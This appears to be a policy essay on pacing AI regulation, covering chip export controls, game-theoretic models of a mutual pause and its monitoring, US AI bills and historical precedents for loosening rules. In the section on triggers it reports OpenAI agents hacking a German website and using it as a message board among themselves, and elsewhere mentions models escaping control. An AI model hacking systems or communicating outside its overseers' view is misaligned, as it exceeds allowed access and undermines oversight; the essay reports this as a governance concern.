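American export controls had kept advanced chips out of China but left Chinese companies free to rent them in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on 19 November, aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because officials fear that chips are leaking through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,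 the rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to those countries, with an exception for American companies there.

The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The chip rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Chinese companies can't easily replace the chips at home. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei is projected to supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cut-off, though, and licences or smuggling may soften the effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the clampdown on distillation as hitting Chinese developers together, so it will be hard to tell later which measure worked.

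In Gan's scenario, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens this to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second. On these numbers, guarding models and methods allows a longer pause than restricting chips does.

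Both measures could also backfire. 祁 points out that they force Chinese companies to rely on their own models, data and methods. The United States can pause for longer if those companies fall behind as a result, but if they learn to keep pace by themselves, an American pause will no longer slow them, and the time they need to catch up will shrink towards the length of the American lead.

### Why a mutual pause has a clock

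The leader in Gan's scenario can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake. A mutual 12-month pause is hardly any safer than a solo one, with a 27% risk of catastrophe compared with 29%. An agreement is valuable because it allows a longer pause. If both countries comply, the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. But if the follower still poses a danger after the leader has finished, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%.

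Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so a follower that breaks the pause later can catch up faster. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen capability. After two years of compliance, the capability gap is the same, but the follower has 16 times as much computing power and could close the gap in under six months. The leader would then have less than half as long to notice and respond.

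Gan then asks whether monitoring can still deter cheating, using invented values. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a renewed race 1.0. If the other side detects a cheat in time, it resumes development and the race is on again. With a chance p of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, or p ≥ 32%.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month |
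|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs 27 times the detection rate, so neither will pay for a detection rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required rate passes that limit at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, so they won't achieve the low risks of 24- and 36-month pauses unless something changes.

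Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement most. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and a country that began cheating then could not catch up before a 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the longest the agreement can last falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit rises to 25.5 months. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any of these limits, though its easily destroyed chips are meant to offset the growth in computing power.

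The exact dates deserve little weight, since Gan chose the values for illustration. At a 32% detection rate, a country determined to cheat would also succeed about two times in three. The danger that makes a pause worthwhile can also make it harder to enforce, because the threat to restart has to be believable. If racing carries the 80% risk in Gan's own scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so under those risks the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

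A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Chip controls slow the follower's catch-up, which makes a deal easier to police. But if they also raise the share of control the leader would win in a renewed race from 50% to 55%, a deal that preserves that split offers the follower less, and the limit falls to 10.8 months.

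### What China says about the danger

An agreement also needs a Chinese government that wants one. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

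The essay may be preparation for a deal, because party journals often signal which ideas officials can safely take up. The AI Futures Project thinks China might match American restraint even without a treaty, since it also wants AI development to go safely. A more sceptical reading is that the essay commits nobody to anything, and that a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. The planning agency's standards fit either reading, because a government can regulate AI strictly at home while trying to catch up, and China Daily was celebrating the narrowing gap only a month earlier.

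Statements alone will not show whether a government fears losing control of AI or just hopes to slow its rival. One that fears losing control should be willing to declare its large data centres and let foreign inspectors into them. American officials could learn more about China's intentions by proposing a small trial of such inspections than by studying the essay, and China could test American intentions in the same way.

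## Whether governments can tighten or loosen rules in time

Even a government that understands the danger and can trust its rivals has to change its own rules fast enough to matter. A staged policy has option value only if officials can both tighten light rules when danger appears and lift strict ones when it doesn't. Amodei links this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

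### How long it takes to tighten

Congress is usually slow. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. By December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed a single enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. The act took 11 months from first introduction to signature. Congress can move much faster in an emergency. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

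After a statute passes, an agency often has to write detailed rules and ask the public to comment on them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 such rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. In March 2022 Congress ordered rules on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the agency responsible missed the October 2025 deadline. Emergency orders are much quicker because the power already exists and an official only has to make a finding.

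AI advances faster than most of these processes. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled roughly every seven months. The table applies that rate to several timetables, including those of the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, two of the three main bills in Congress.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from published draft to introduced bill | 7 weeks | 1.2 times |
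| FRONTIER Act, deadline for writing its main rules | 180 days | 1.8 times |
| SAFE AI Act, wait before most measures start | 18 months | 6 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 times |
| Average of GAO's 16 rules | 4 years | 116 times |

Task length is a poor measure of danger, and the trend may not last. A comparison with the AI Futures Project's illustrative timeline is more worrying. It puts 18 months between fully automated coding and AI that beats the best human experts. If the SAFE AI Act became law when coding was fully automated, most of its measures would not start until AI could beat those experts.

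### The three bills in Congress

On 4 December 2026 the three bills differed in what they would let officials stop and in who would do the testing.

| Bill | What officials could block | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | Independent organisations |
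| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous, or growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | Government staff inside the companies |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As introduced, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In response to such a risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls this the first introduced federal bill that would let someone turn off a frontier model.

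The regulator would have more power to stop a model than to find out when it should. Developers would have 72 hours to report that they had lost control of a model, even if it had harmed nobody. But according to the commentary, the regulator could not demand documents or compel testimony, and only the outside assessors of the very largest developers, about five companies, would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. The Secretary would not have to act. The July bill would also have given the new office 180 days to write its rules, and large developers a year to publish safety frameworks and start annual audits, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

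Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require more before a release than the other two, because developers could not release a model without the regulator's approval. Regulatory delay usually lets releases go ahead, but under this bill it would prevent them. However, the licensing system would work only once the regulator had working tests and competent organisations to run them.

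The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's capabilities, or the inputs to its models, may grow. The centre could also require a set amount of human oversight, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. A Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, backs it alongside two Democrats. One of the Democrats, Sara Jacobs, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the proposal is "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections.

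The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the July FRONTIER Act still in committee. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would start in December 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will be doing all AI research by then.

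An emergency order also works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. Adopting this measure early would impose little burden, since it restricts nobody until someone uses it.

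### State laws and the executive order

States have moved faster than Congress, but only to require disclosure. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill, and he signed SB 53 nearly 20 months after a state senator introduced that earlier one. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours but doesn't apply until January 2027. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Officials in California and New York can fine companies that break these laws but can't use the laws to block a model.

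A new federal law could weaken these protections. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden parts of all three state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this override did not depend on the bill's own duties staying in force. If a court had struck down the federal disclosure rules, the states would still have lost theirs. A Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But all three bills now under consideration would keep stronger state laws in place.

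The federal government relies on an executive order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by early June 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House followed this in October with its Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

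The Trump administration changed direction quickly. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the administration had dismissed worries about AI and national security and mostly tried to override state safety laws. But the next president can undo an executive order just as quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later.

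### What the power to loosen is worth

Supporters of an early pause depend on governments being able to loosen rules later, as much as supporters of light rules depend on governments being able to tighten them. With probabilities of 50/30/20, an immediate pause has an expected loss of 14.75 units in the decision table. Suppose that, if the world turns out to be easy, the government has a chance r of lifting the pause early enough to save 4 of the 6 units the pause would otherwise lose, and that it never lifts a pause by mistake in the hard world. The expected loss is then 14.75 − 2r.

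If r is 1, pausing first has an expected loss of 12.75, compared with 13.6 for starting with regulation and a fairly good trigger. If r is below about 0.58, starting with regulation and the trigger is better. So a person's view of whether governments ever lift a restriction can alone decide which tier to start with.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union has just shown that it can loosen AI rules quickly. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, took 39 months to pass. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review reported that the package postponed the high-risk duties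 to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU acted because the technical standards that companies would have used to comply weren't ready and politicians worried that the rules would hold back European business, not because of new evidence about danger. Civil-society groups called the package a retreat from rights that the law had only just created. Their complaint is partly justified, since nobody had shown that the systems were safer than legislators had expected. But enforcing duties that companies had no settled way to meet would have been a poor alternative.

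From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The EU can evidently tighten some rules and loosen others in one law. It is less clear whether it could do so for frontier models, because the postponed duties concern how people use AI, not how companies train it.

### Recombinant DNA

The best precedent for loosening rules in response to evidence is from genetics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because a modified bacterium might spread disease. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, researchers agreed to replace this moratorium with safety precautions graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a ban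 on the most dangerous experiments.

Researchers then tested the danger by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, if they infected the mice at all. Specialists also concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and the feared epidemic never came. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979, four and a half years after Berg's letter, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

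This was possible because scientists could answer the key question cheaply and safely, and because NIH could change its guidelines without asking Congress. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 that would have put controls into law, but none passed. An agency could adjust AI rules in the same way if a statute left the details to it. But the key question about AI mostly can't be answered cheaply and safely. Nobody can safely put a model in a position to seize control and see what it does, so a government waiting for an equally clear result might keep its AI restrictions far longer than NIH did.

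### The gain-of-function pause

The second biological case went less smoothly. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and NIH soon let roughly half of them continue.

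The pause had no fixed end date and lasted 38 months, until the health department adopted a process in December 2017 for reviewing such projects one at a time. A long risk assessment had informed the new process but had not settled how dangerous the research was. Officials lifted the pause because they now had a process for managing the risk, much as the halt in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once a department was ready.

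Critics thought the new review covered too little, since only a handful of projects ever went through it. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether a laboratory accident had started the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. The government had tightened its rules, loosened them and tightened them again within 11 years. This history should reassure anyone who fears that restrictions are permanent, but the second tightening came more than five years after the pandemic began.

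### Nuclear power and the ratchet

People who doubt that governments ever loosen rules usually point to nuclear power. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that American regulators kept adding requirements, often to plants already under construction, which forced builders to tear out finished work. He called this "regulatory ratcheting" and estimated that it had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant.

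Later critics argued that the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" tightens as nuclear plants become cheaper to run. The rule sets no level at which exposure is low enough. When running costs fall, owners can afford more protection, so more protection becomes "reasonable" and the saving disappears. An AI law that demanded the lowest achievable risk could tighten in the same way, whereas a fixed cap on risk would require nothing more of a developer already below it.

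How much regulation raised the cost of American nuclear plants is disputed. In a 2020 study of construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision. The cost of the containment building, a safety structure, more than doubled over a longer period, but only partly because of safety rules. Poor productivity on building sites was another cause. Stricter rules can also add to supervision and delay, so regulation may account for some of the indirect expenses. Even so, the study suggests that Cohen's fourfold estimate is too high as a measure of regulation alone.

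Nuclear rules have also loosened. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that generally requires it to show that a new demand on an existing plant brings a substantial safety benefit worth its cost. It has since let many plants run for decades beyond their original licences, and in 2024 Congress told it to license new reactors more efficiently. But this correction took decades, and if alignment turned out to be easy, correcting AI rules that slowly would lose most of what people could have gained from AI in the meantime.

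### Backlash after a false alarm

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. No pandemic came, and the episode embarrassed the government for years, though it is hard to prove that it made people ignore later warnings.

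Tornadoes provide better data because forecasters issue so many warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher. But in four surveys in the south-eastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. It is therefore plausible but not established that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, and neither study examined a response as costly as halting an industry.

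The decision table counts false alarms only in the easy and intermediate worlds, but a government in the hard world could also pause too early, over a model that turns out to be harmless, and then fail to persuade voters to support another pause. For a rough calculation, suppose this happens in a fifth of hard worlds and halves the chance of a later pause starting in time. With the fairly good trigger, that chance falls from 80% to 72% when averaged over all hard worlds. This adds about a third of a unit to the expected loss, as much as the trigger's false alarms add in the other two worlds together.

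### Backlash after an accident

But a visible accident can lead a government to restrict a technology quickly and replace it with a more dangerous one. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost at once, and it closed its last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that air pollution from the coal plants that partly replaced the reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

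The ban on new data centres that IFP fears would be a similar mistake. It would restrict a hospital's AI tools along with the training of dangerous models, while companies could keep running risky experiments on the chips they already have. Amodei thinks that people who oppose data centres are often expressing wider anxiety about jobs and money. If he is right, a safety law alone won't calm them.

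The accidents of 2026 have so far led to bills more than crude bans. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts both appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a draft in June and spent seven weeks revising it, so it was not a panicked response. This is good evidence for preparing early, because a legislator who already has a careful draft when an accident happens has less reason to write a blunt one. Political attention doesn't last, though. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the Senate was still on its summer recess in early September, as more incidents came out.

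### Misuse and capture

Governments can use emergency powers beyond their original purpose. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, intelligence agencies collected the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. In May 2015, more than 13 years after the Act was passed, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme a month later.

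An official who can halt a model could use that power to threaten a company that annoys the president, or to help its competitor. To limit such abuse, the July FRONTIER Act would require the government to justify an order at a fast court hearing and withdraw it once the risk had passed. The bill would also make the Commerce Secretary the only federal official who could restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, and would put the new regulator under an official whom the Secretary could dismiss at will. Fewer people could then abuse the power, but nobody else in the federal government could restrict a model on those grounds if the Secretary was unwilling to.

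Companies can also shape a law to suit themselves. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In June Amodei had also wanted testers to examine a fourth danger, automated AI research, but the draft does not include it.

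Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said it had advocated them openly since June. The draft's thresholds also resemble California's, so they are not unusual. The danger is that Congress could be satisfied with a weak federal law and lose interest in passing a stronger one.

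Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who hopes a developer will hire it again still has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the draft's payment rule isn't enough. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

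### Expiry dates and reviews

Expiry dates work best when the person who holds the power can't renew it alone. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it. By contrast, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders fall between these two cases, since the Secretary could renew them but would need a new finding that a court could examine.

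An expiry date also favours whoever wants fewer restrictions, because a restriction lapses if officials can't agree to renew it. That is reasonable for an emergency order against one company, but dangerous for a pause in a world where alignment is hard.

A review date avoids this by leaving the rule in place while officials reconsider it. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, under which countries agreed to have scientists reassess the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the change then binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 members agreed to end most use of the main ozone-destroying gases by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Industry had found substitutes by then, which made agreement much easier than it would be for AI.

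The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. PRIA reports that the regulator could raise its thresholds but not lower them. As developers learn to get more from each operation, models below the threshold could become as dangerous as those above it are today, and the Canary Institute wants the regulator to be able to lower it. The bill required a review at least every two years. In two years, AI could complete tasks about 11 times as long if that length kept doubling every seven months.

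Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, says in Capitol Releases that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. He would rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. They could change their tests faster than an agency, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who hires them.

### Triggers and staff

An automatic rule change saves time only if legislators let it take effect. In 1997 Congress passed a formula that would automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. When the cuts became large, Congress overrode them 17 times, then repealed the formula in 2015. Governments would face similar pressure to override a trigger that halted a profitable AI company. The trigger would be more likely to survive if overriding it required a new law rather than just a decision by the company or regulator, although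 the Medicare case shows that Congress will pass such a law if enough people complain.

Triggers also fail if nobody reports that the condition has been met. Irwin writes that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of this on 4 September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened that delay, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the incident.

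The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal requirement for models to pass testing before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

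Permanent staff need the backing of a statute. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has one and has lasted about sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate cyberattacks, had no statute and no power to demand evidence. The administration dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a major breach of telephone companies.

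The clearest evidence that more staff can speed up reviews comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use them to hire reviewers. GAO found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Critics said the fees made the agency too friendly to the companies it regulated, so a government that wants fast reviews of AI may do better to pay for the staff itself. The July FRONTIER Act appropriated no money for its new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what that office would have had to set up in its first 180 days, including a licensing system for the independent testers and a confidential channel for incident reports.
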